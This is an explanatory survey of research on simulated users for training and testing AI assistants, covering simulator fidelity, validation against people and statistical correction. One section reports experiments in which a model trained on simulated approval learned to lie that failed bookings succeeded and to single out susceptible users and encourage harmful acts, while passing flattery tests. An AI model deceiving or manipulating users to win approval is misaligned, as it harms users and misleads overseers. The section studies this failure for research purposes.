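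Suh and colleagues propose pairing each assistant with simulators it has not trained with, as a cheaper check than a human study. The judges gave the role-play-trained assistant 88.5 out of 100 with its own simulator but 72.9 with the learned one. The assistant trained with the learned simulator scored 88.7 and 82.5. The same assistant therefore did better in this check and in the human study. However, the starting assistant scored 60.9 with the learned simulator, so by this measure training with plain role-play improved it by 12 points, while participants saw no improvement. The judges were the two models that had supplied the reward, so the assistant may simply have learned to produce responses they score highly.

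Larger role-playing models did not produce significantly better assistants. Replacing the 14B model with the newer Qwen3-32B raised the share of requirements met from 57.7% to 59.2%, and the resulting assistant beat the one trained with the 14B model 52.3% of the time, which could be due to chance. Using a 32B learned simulator raised the share from 61.5% to 64.8%, and the resulting assistant beat the one trained with the 14B version 56.8% of the time. But 32B is still small, and the leading models in AgentPersonaBench followed their personas far more reliably than weaker ones did. This study doesn't show what would happen if one of those leading models played the user.

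A team with plenty of real conversations may not need a simulator. For the last row of the table, Suh and colleagues took real conversations, had the assistant write the next reply at each point, and rewarded each reply on its own. This assistant did as well on WildBench as the one trained with the learned simulator, but WildBench favours this method because it also tests single replies. With all five simulators tried, the judges gave slightly higher scores to the assistant trained with the learned simulator. The difference was at most 2.2 points out of 100, and no people compared the two assistants.

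### How to train a simulated user

Suh and colleagues followed the training method from *Flipping the Dialogue*, which introduced a simulator called UserLM. The method swaps the usual roles, so the model reads the assistant's replies and learns to write the user's next message. It also learns to end the conversation after the assistant's last reply, so a conversation with three user messages gives four training examples. GPT-4o summarised what each user wanted, and the model learned to write messages that fitted the summary. People need the summary to steer the simulator towards a task, but it has to be fairly vague, because the simulator just repeats a summary that contains every detail.

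UserLM was much better than prompted models at predicting what people wrote and at knowing when to stop. On maths and coding problems, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 57.4% when UserLM played the user and 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user too. The study presents the lower figure as more realistic, which is plausible, but no people attempted the same tasks. UserLM also left out more of the information the assistant needed. It was far more likely to add demands not in the task (43.8% against 1.1%), so some of the 17-point drop may come from simulated users asking for the wrong thing.

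The study's results support the claim that a better assistant isn't necessarily a better simulated user, but they are mixed on its stronger claim that better assistants make worse simulators. GPT-4o was much worse than GPT-4o-mini at staying in the user's role (38.9% against 80.2%), but its opening messages were more varied and it copied less from its instructions. In both pairs of models compared, the larger one did better on three of six measures and worse on the other three, sometimes by tiny amounts.

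UserLM also predicted people's messages better when its training started from a base model, meaning one with no instruction tuning. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that a base model can already simulate people well without further training. They describe the distribution of human messages as a mixture:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

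In this formula, u is the next message, c is the conversation so far, and z is everything unstated about the speaker, such as mood, beliefs and aims. A base model has learned from text by a vast number of people, so when it continues a conversation, it in effect picks a plausible speaker and writes what that person would say. A few real messages from someone narrow the choice of speaker. Instruction tuning replaces this mixture of speakers with one consistent voice.

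Kang and colleagues compared seven models before and after instruction tuning. For the base versions, people's messages were about as predictable as the models' own. For the tuned versions, the models' own messages were very predictable and people's were much less so. Base models' messages sometimes stray from the subject or from what the user wanted. To prevent this, the researchers had a base model write several candidate messages and a tuned model choose one without editing it. This combination had the best overall accuracy and diversity in their experiments.

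*HumanLM* trains a model to capture a person's state of mind as well as their wording. During training, the model describes one of six aspects of the user's likely state (belief, goal, emotion, value, stance or way of communicating), and a judge scores the description against what the person wrote. The model is also trained to write whole replies. A single score for a reply would not show whether the opinion or the tone was wrong.

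In a test with 111 people, each participant answered a Reddit post and then compared their answer with three simulated ones. HumanLM's was the most similar 41.4% of the time, against 30.6% for the model it was built from and 27.9% for a version trained only on whole replies. The states help with the current reply, but HumanLM works them out afresh for each message, so it has no preference state that lasts from one conversation to the next.

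Kang and colleagues object to training simulators on a judge's scores, citing evidence that this can make a model worse at predicting what people really write. Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Recon*, found a related problem. They trained a model to reason about a person and then write that person's next message, rewarding it only for how well the message matched the real one. When they gave its reasoning to another model to help it predict the person, the reasoning won only 38.4% of comparisons with explanations made up after the fact. This is evidence against the reasoning, but not necessarily against the messages the trained model writes.

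These simulators tend to do best on the kind of measure they were trained for. UserLM predicts people's words very well. But on HumanLM's benchmark, where a judge looks for the person's main points, UserLM scored 2.47 out of 100 on conversations with assistants, lower than an ordinary prompted model. HumanLM scored 6.08, which is also low.

### Why specialised simulators can lose to prompted ones

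Specialised simulators did worse than the best prompted models on Zhou and colleagues' User-Sim Index, yet training with Suh and colleagues' learned simulator produced a better assistant than training with role-play. These results are compatible because Suh and colleagues built both simulators on the same model, so their result shows what fine-tuning adds to that model. A much larger prompted model might still be a better simulator than a small fine-tuned one.

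The tasks also differed. The index uses τ-bench's customers, who have detailed instructions, whereas people in WildChat ask for whatever they like. Suh and colleagues expect their simulator to struggle to play such customers, because it was trained to work from a short goal rather than thousands of words of specifications.

When a simulator is used for training, close resemblance to a person may matter less than exposing the assistant to a wide range of situations, as Ai found with older dialogue systems. Suh and colleagues compared their simulators on nine measures of resemblance to real users. Scores on some, such as message length and stopping at the right point, broadly tracked the quality of the assistants trained with the simulators, but scores on others, such as the use of capital letters, did not. The most direct test would be to train an assistant with the index's best prompted simulator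 and have people try it.

### Invented preferences that worked on real people

Realistic messages matter less if the assistant only has to learn what a user likes. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to infer a person's tastes from a handful of choices. The training data for general questions came from 1,500 invented people. The model saw a few pairs of answers with one person's choices marked, and learned to favour the answer that person would choose for a new question. No conversation takes place, so the invented people need consistent tastes but don't have to write like real users.

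If a persona doesn't mention diet, a language model may choose vegan cake for that person in one question and a steakhouse in the next. Singh and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o look for choices that the persona left open, pick an answer at random and add a detail to the persona so that later choices would be consistent with it. The average uncertainty of the choices fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. For a choice between two answers, that is like going from a 66–34 split to a 97–3 split.

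A model listed several viewpoints on each question and wrote an answer from each one, so that the answers would vary. For example, someone who wants to learn to cook could watch videos, buy a recipe book or take a class. When several models wrote the answers, the average similarity between answers fell from 0.94 to 0.71, where 1 means identical.

Fifty real people then made some choices and judged answers to 11 new questions. They preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 68.2% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on the varied answers 72.3% of the time. So training on simulated preferences can improve an assistant for real people. It is less clear that personalisation caused the improvement. With simulated users, ordinary preference training, which doesn't use the individual's earlier choices, beat the original model 72.4% of the time, compared with 82.6% for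 the personalised method. The human study didn't include ordinary preference training, so much of the 68.2% could come from answers that most people would like better.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, went back to simulated conversation, but gave each user a recorded preference about how the assistant should behave. One user wants no questions, another wants them only at the beginning, and another wants them in a particular format. There are 20 preferences in all, eight of which the researchers kept out of training. The user starts with a vague request, such as fixing a fault in some software, and the simulator has the full description. The reward is:

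R = R_task + R_effort + R_preference

The first term rewards doing the task correctly. The second adds 0.05 if every question the assistant asks is easy to answer from the full description. It subtracts 0.1 for each question the user can't answer and 0.5 for each one that would require the user to do some work. The third adds 0.05 for respecting the preference, with deductions for violating it. Simple rules check six of the preferences, and a language model judges the rest.

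With this reward, a 36B model's score for finding the right code to change rose from 38.6 to 56.3, and it followed the user's preference 89% of the time, up from 69%. When the reward covered only the task, the task score rose just as much, but preference-following fell to 57%. Rewarding only task success can therefore make an assistant better at the task but worse at following the user's preferences.

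Sun and colleagues had 33 people with programming experience use three assistants on 100 tasks. The participants rated the trained assistant 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 for the model it came from and 3.79 for GPT-5. It solved 71% of the problems and its starting model solved 70%, so the higher rating probably came from how it interacted with people. But it also asked more high-effort questions than the other two, even though each one carried a penalty of 0.5 in training. The simulator had the full description in its prompt, whereas a person has to read and understand it.

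Sun and colleagues used only role-playing simulated users, which had produced no detectable improvement with people in Suh and colleagues' plain version. The studies aren't directly comparable, because Sun and colleagues used a much larger assistant and very different tasks. A likely reason for their better result is that the reward depended less on a judge's general impression. Code could check the solution and some of the preferences, and the assistant had a specific skill to learn, asking useful questions in the way the user wanted. However, the preferences stayed fixed, so the training didn't teach the assistant to notice when they changed.

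### Manipulation learned from simulated approval

Developers can also use the user's approval as the assistant's reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can go badly. The researchers had Llama-3-8B talk to simulated users, and language models rated its replies as those users might. They trained Llama-3-8B on these ratings over several rounds.

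The users wanted therapy-like conversations, help with a booking, advice about a risky choice or answers to political questions. In the booking tasks, the booking always failed, but the user couldn't see this and tended to give a bad rating if told. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In the therapy conversations, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again, and approved of replies that encouraged them. The assistant gave sensible advice at first but learned to encourage them within a few rounds.

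Few real people would reward a therapist for that, so the researchers made most users approve of good advice and only a few approve of encouragement. Even when just 2% were susceptible, the assistant learned to identify and encourage them while behaving well with everyone else. With 100 users, good advice for all pleases 98 and encouragement for all pleases two, but an assistant that tells users apart and adapts to each, as a personalised assistant is meant to, pleases all 100.

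The obvious remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety training data made little difference in the therapy conversations, even when it made up as much as 75% of the total. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking tasks the assistant stopped lying and learned to talk people out of their trips instead. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the assistant that targeted 2% of users scored no differently from the original.

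The researchers designed these users to be exploitable, and no real people took part, so the experiments don't show how often this would happen with a real product. The simulated users also had no stored preferences. The assistant learned to win approval from users who were already susceptible, whereas Carroll and colleagues analysed lasting changes of preference in theory. But similar behaviour has appeared with real people. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people who checked their answers.

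Later work has found milder forms of the same problem. Suh and colleagues found that training with plain role-play raised the judges' scores a good deal but did not make people like the assistant any better. They cite the manipulation experiments as a warning, and used different judges for WildBench so that an assistant could not score well just by fitting the preferences of the judges used in training.

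A reward that depends on what actually happened is harder to game than one that depends on the user's approval. If the booking simulator had checked whether a ticket existed, as τ-bench checks its database, the assistant would have gained nothing by lying about the ticket. A therapy conversation has no such record, but a simulator could store what the user wants separately from her ratings and reward the assistant for serving those wants, provided the assistant can't change what is stored.

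## Checking a simulator against people and correcting its estimates

A simulator can be accurate enough for one purpose and misleading for another, so anyone who claims that a simulator is valid should specify the people it stands for, the behaviour it predicts, the assistant they are using and the decision that depends on the result. For example, a team might claim that its simulated users predict how often American customers of an online shop complete a return with the current assistant, accurately enough to decide whether that rate is above 60%. An error of five percentage points would not change the decision if the true rate were 80%, but it could reverse the decision if the rate were 62%.

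*Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) starts each simulated study with a similar list: the target population, the material under test, the comparison and the decision. One of its 12 studies for companies shows why the behaviour has to be specific. About 98% of simulated users thought a cheaper introductory offer was a good deal, but only about 51% would subscribe. Finding that real people also liked the offer would be weak evidence of how many would pay for it. The paper presents its results as hypotheses to test with people, not as validated predictions.

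### Four kinds of accuracy

Suppose 100 people use an assistant, and 60 like short answers while 40 like long ones. A simulator could write messages that any reader would take for human and still get the population wrong by making all 100 simulated users ask for short answers. Giving each simulated user a random preference, with a 60% chance of short answers, would fix the split, but it would match the preferences of only 52 of the 100 people on average (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52).

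A simulator that copied each person's taste from past conversations could get all 100 right. Suppose the developers then change the assistant so that its short answers leave out the reasons, and 30 of the 60 people who asked for short answers start asking for long ones. The copying simulator would still have 60 users asking for short answers and miss the effect of the change. A simulator that made half of its short-answer users switch would predict the effect correctly, even if it didn't identify which people switched.

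A team that wants to estimate its current assistant's success rate mainly needs the simulated users, as a group, to match the real user population. Testing personalisation requires the simulator to be accurate about individual users, and choosing between the current assistant and a new one requires simulated users to respond to the change as real users would.

### Looking plausible

For *PersonaForge* (2026), annotators read 64 transcripts and judged whether each user was a person or an AI. They were right 51.6% of the time, about the same as guessing. This is good evidence that the simulated users looked human to those readers, but a program may detect differences that readers miss, as with PersonaFactory's rewritten messages.

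In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) tried to detect simulated customers in conversations with a shopping assistant. A language model was right 57% of the time without training and 99% of the time after training on examples. A simple program that looked only at single words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time. The trained model gave simulated conversations an average human-likeness score of 0.004, where 1 means certainly human.

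That score depends heavily on the detector's training data. A detector trained on one prompted simulator gave conversations from a fine-tuned simulator an average of 0.963, while a detector trained on the fine-tuned simulator gave them 0.000. A very low score also doesn't necessarily mean that the difference from human writing matters. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer in τ-bench, its writing was very unlike people's, but it gave accurate success rates.

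### Comparing whole populations

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with real WildChat users. The researchers took 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and gave each simulator the same goals. A language model described the user's behaviour in every conversation, covering requests, responses to the assistant, background information, style and what each utterance does, classified in two standard ways. The researchers turned these descriptions into vectors and grouped them by similarity into 500 clusters.

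They then compared the share of real conversations in each cluster, P(c), with the share of simulated ones, Q(c), using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS = ½ Σ P(c) log[P(c)/M(c)] + ½ Σ Q(c) log[Q(c)/M(c)]

M(c) is the average of P(c) and Q(c). With natural logarithms, the result is 0 if the shares are identical and 0.69 if no cluster contains both real and simulated users. If there were two clusters, terse and not terse, and 50% of real users and 10% of simulated users were terse, the result would be 0.10.

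| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

UserLM did best on writing, but it was trained on WildChat, so it may have seen some of the same conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro's simulated coders sent terse messages or gave blunt orders too rarely, and greeted and thanked the assistant too often. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation lowered the coding gap to 0.226, because the two models' habits differ somewhat. Mixing models with similar habits didn't help.

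People could usually tell which descriptions belonged together. Shown two from one cluster and one from another, 15 annotators picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time. But the real users had talked to ChatGPT and the simulated ones to a Qwen model, so some of the gap between them may come from the assistants. The comparison between real users doesn't control for this, because both groups had used ChatGPT.

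A builder also can't work out what to fix from a single number. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) presents realsim, a framework that measures eight dimensions separately: intent, feedback, emotion, personal details, knowledge, length, language and errors. The researchers collected about 1,000 real conversations in 16 domains, from cybersecurity to poetry, and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. For dimensions with categories, such as feedback, they measured the percentage of labels that would have to change for the simulated mix to match the real one.

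| Simulator | Words per conversation | Feedback gap | Personal details gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | – | – |
| UserLM | 90 | 6.7% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, "a human user" | 418 | 45.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, persona fitted to the task | 524 | 45.3% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.2, "a human user" | 659 | 27.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2, persona fitted to the task | 2,102 | 27.3% | 91.5% |

A more relevant persona made the simulated users talk about their relationships, past and plans more than real users do. UserLM came closest to real users on most dimensions, though some of the real conversations were again from WildChat. Its messages were short partly because the researchers rejected any longer than 25 words. Real users' messages averaged about 21 words.

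The simulators also did not reproduce differences between domains. In job applications, real users mostly asked the assistant to write or edit something, whereas users simulated with GPT-4o-mini asked how to do it themselves. A test with those simulated users would measure the assistant's advice more than its writing.

Liu and colleagues say that researchers often check only whether simulated and real conversations lead to the same verdict on an assistant (concurrent validity). They want researchers to also check whether the simulated conversations resemble real ones (content validity). Checking both seems right for a simulator that will be used to test new assistants, because a correct verdict on one assistant may be luck. Liu and colleagues suspect that their simulated users would make assistants look too good, but they did not measure this.

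Matching a population can also hide serious faults in individual conversations. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had a model replay the users from real projects, such as building a web app. They then deliberately introduced ten kinds of fault, such as changing the user's goal, removing requirements, or telling the user to approve broken work. Four existing sets of measures each detected at most six of the ten faults, and the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none. When all the simulated users were told to approve broken work, every consistency measure in one set almost always scored them higher than the normal replays.

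Ending conversations too early raised some scores for resemblance to the population. The normal replays were longer than real sessions, so cutting them short brought their average length closer to the real one, even though the simulated users now left before checking the work. Zhou and colleagues detected all ten faults with their own measures, but they had also designed the faults, and they counted a fault as detected if any one measure flagged it.

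### Changing the assistant

*ConvApparel* tests whether simulated users react realistically to an assistant unlike those in their training data. Meshi and colleagues recorded 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes as if for themselves. A helpful assistant handled about 80% of the tasks. The rest went to one that subtly misread requests, asked irrelevant questions, offered fun facts and used a deliberately worsened search engine. After each conversation, participants reviewed it and reported how they had felt at each turn. They reported frustration in 16% of turns with the bad assistant and 6% with the good one.

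The researchers built three simulators on Gemini models. One had only written instructions, one also received the three most similar real conversations at each turn, and one was fine-tuned on real conversations. For the main test, the last two could use only conversations with the good assistant, and all three then shopped with the bad one. The table gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from people who used the bad assistant, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap:

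| Behaviour | Instructions only | With real examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.872 | 0.649 | 0.436 |
| Words written | 0.755 | 0.557 | 0.154 |
| Preferences stated | 0.838 | 0.500 | 0.243 |
| Recommendations accepted | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.015 |
| Greetings and thanks | 0.068 | 0.147 | 0.177 |

The two simulators with real data were closer to people on most of the 11 measures. Meshi and Goldman (2026) report in *ConvApparel*, a blog post on the same project, that the simulator with only instructions remained unnaturally polite and patient.

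Its distance on number of turns was already 0.791 with the good assistant, so a failure to adapt doesn't fully explain its poor result. The clearest sign of that failure is in its stated preferences, where the distance rose from 0.250 with the good assistant to 0.838 with the bad one. A stricter test would compare how much people and simulated users each changed between the two assistants.

Oddly, the simulator fine-tuned without data from the bad assistant matched that assistant's users better on eight of the 11 measures than one fine-tuned on the full dataset. It is hard to see why leaving out relevant data would help, so results may vary a good deal between training runs.

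Frustration is harder to check than behaviour. A language model's ratings of shoppers' frustration had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with the shoppers' own reports, and outside readers' ratings did no better, at 0.12. The model's ratings correlated much more closely with the readers' (0.49). A simulator can therefore match how frustrated people appear in a transcript without matching how frustrated they are. The study covers only one kind of bad assistant.

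Training can make a simulated user less responsive to a new assistant. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, criticise the common practice of labelling finished conversations and fine-tuning a simulator to act out the labels. A label such as "frustrated user" partly reflects what the original assistant did. A simulator that learned frustration as a fixed trait could stay frustrated with a much better assistant, and the assistant's developers would wrongly conclude that it was no better.

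Companies can also check simulated reactions against past A/B tests, in which they showed two versions of something to different groups of customers. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Benomar, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) used personas based on shopping records to predict the winners of 40 A/B tests of visual designs. The predictions were correct in 75% of the tests that measured clicks and 80% of those that measured subscriptions.

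There were 20 tests of each kind, so the agents got 15 and 16 right. Guessing would get at least 15 right only 2% of the time, but the researchers also chose the best of four question formats on the same tests and left out tests with unclear results. Accuracy on clicks was 75% when an agent saw both designs together, but 40% when it rated one design at a time, as a customer would see it. These agents are therefore better at comparing designs than at behaving like customers.

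### Correcting an average with a small human sample

A team can still use a biased simulator if people attempt some of the same tasks, because the team can then estimate the bias and subtract it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced the general method and calls the estimated error the rectifier.

Suppose an assistant succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated conversations, each on a different task. The team also has people attempt 100 other tasks from the same pool, and runs the simulator on those too. On these paired tasks, the assistant succeeds with 50% of people and 68% of simulated users. The corrected estimate is:

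70% + (50% − 68%) = 52%

In symbols:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f̃ⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

N is the number of simulated runs without a human result, and f̃ⱼ is the result of run j. For each of the n paired tasks, Yᵢ is the human result and fᵢ is the simulated one. If the simulator adds 18 points on average, it raises both simulated averages by that amount, and the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The estimate is therefore right on average, however biased the simulator is.

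This requires the paired tasks to be a random sample of the tasks the team cares about, and the people to be a fair sample of its users. The team also can't use the same 100 results to improve the simulator's prompt, because the simulator could then look accurate on those tasks while staying biased on the other 1,000.

Being right on average doesn't make the estimate precise. Its variance is:

Var(θ̂) = σ_f²/N + (σ_Y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_Yσ_f)/n

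Here σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the human and simulated results, and ρ is the correlation between them across tasks. An estimate from the human results alone has a variance of σ_Y²/n. The correction therefore helps only if the simulator tends to succeed and fail on the same tasks as people.

In the example, the human results alone give a success rate of 50%, with a standard error of 5.0 points. The precision of the corrected estimate of 52% depends on how many of the 100 paired tasks had different human and simulated results. At least 18 must have differed, because the human and simulated success rates on those tasks are 18 points apart.

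| Tasks with different results | Correlation | Standard error of the 52% | People needed for the same precision without a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.69 | 4.1 points | 148 |
| 26 | 0.51 | 5.0 points | 101 |
| 34 | 0.34 | 5.7 points | 76 |
| 50 | 0 | 7.0 points | 51 |

With 18 disagreements, using the simulator spares the team from recruiting about 48 more people, but with 34 disagreements, the team would have done better to ignore the 1,000 simulated conversations.

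A later version of the method reduces this risk by multiplying every simulated result by a weight λ. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and a good choice makes it at least as precise as human data alone. Setting λ to 0 ignores the simulator and setting it to 1 gives the formula above. The best value is ρσ_Y / [σ_f(1 + n/N)], which gives a variance of:

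(σ_Y²/n) × [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)]

With 34 disagreements, the best λ is about 0.33. The estimate becomes 50.7%, as precise as results from 112 people instead of 76. But the team has to estimate λ from its small human sample. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that, as a result, the weighted estimate is slightly worse than human data alone if the correlation is zero, and that if the correlation is low, weighting helps only above a minimum sample size.

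Under the last formula, even unlimited simulated runs can reduce the number of people needed by at most a fraction ρ². Halving that number requires a correlation of about 0.71. In *SimulatorArena*, the best correlation between human and simulated ratings of single conversations was 0.36, which would reduce the number by at most 13%. A simulator with a constant error of 18 points but a high correlation is therefore more useful for reducing the number of people needed than one that gets the average right but succeeds on different tasks than people do.

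A correction also applies only to the assistant that people used, because the simulator's scores for a new one may be too high by a different amount. To compare the two reliably, the team needs people to try both.

### When there are no people to compare

Agreement between several simulators may not be a reliable substitute for human data. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, had six models answer 60 opinion questions as people from 12 countries. On average, the models' combined estimate of the share of people in a country who would choose an answer was off by about 20 percentage points. The models shared 58% of their error variance, so they often agreed on a wrong answer.

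About two-thirds of this shared error was the same in every country, so that part cancelled when Zerhoudi compared two countries. He also estimated the error on each question from seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five, which reduced their average error from 19.4 to 12.9 points. A correction can therefore partly carry over to people who weren't in the human sample, at least for the same questions. Disagreement between models was useful for choosing which comparisons to check with people first. But after he removed the 20% with the most disagreement, 54.8% of the remaining comparisons with a clear verdict were still off by more than ten points.

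Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, argue against checking a simulator in one study and then trusting it in the next, because a model's errors can be small on average but related to what the new study examines. They cite a demonstration in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet using its labels in an analysis biased the result by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. They consider unadjusted simulations useful for exploring ideas and choosing what to test, but not for confirming a result.

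### Preferences that change after the check

All these checks compare simulated users with people at one point in time. Suppose a simulator and a survey both show that 80% of a company's users like Socratic questioning in January. By June the true figure is 60%, but the simulator predicts 40% because it overestimates how much new jobs change users' preferences. The January check would have found no error, so a correction based on it would be zero and would leave the June estimate 20 points too low.

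Checking a simulator against people's current preferences is of some use for predicting later ones, because a simulator that gets current preferences wrong will usually start its predictions from the wrong place. But passing this check is no evidence that the simulator's rule for how preferences change is right, since a simulator whose users never change could also pass. *ConvApparel* changes the assistant, but this tests only how people react within one conversation, so it doesn't show whether a simulator can predict what they will want months later.

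HorizonBench's fortnightly surveys begin to test the rule, but they lasted only 13 weeks and did not compare assistants. A fuller study would follow people for longer, record the dates of promotions, moves and other events, and repeat some questions after a day or two to show how much answers vary when little has changed. It would also compare people who had a major event with people who had none. To measure the assistant's influence, researchers would have to assign people to different assistants at random.

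The simulator should make its predictions from the early answers before anyone sees the later ones. Researchers should score the changes it predicts, because if 80% of people keep a preference, a simulator that always predicts no change will be right about 80% of them.

Such a study needs many participants when the event is rare. Estimating how often a promotion changes a preference, to within about ten percentage points, takes roughly 100 promoted people. If 5% of participants were promoted during the study, it would need about 2,000 participants. Researchers could save time by using records of people promoted last year, if those people had been asked the right questions before their promotion. They would then have to assume that this year's users respond to promotion in the same way, and that an assistant released since then hasn't changed how they respond.
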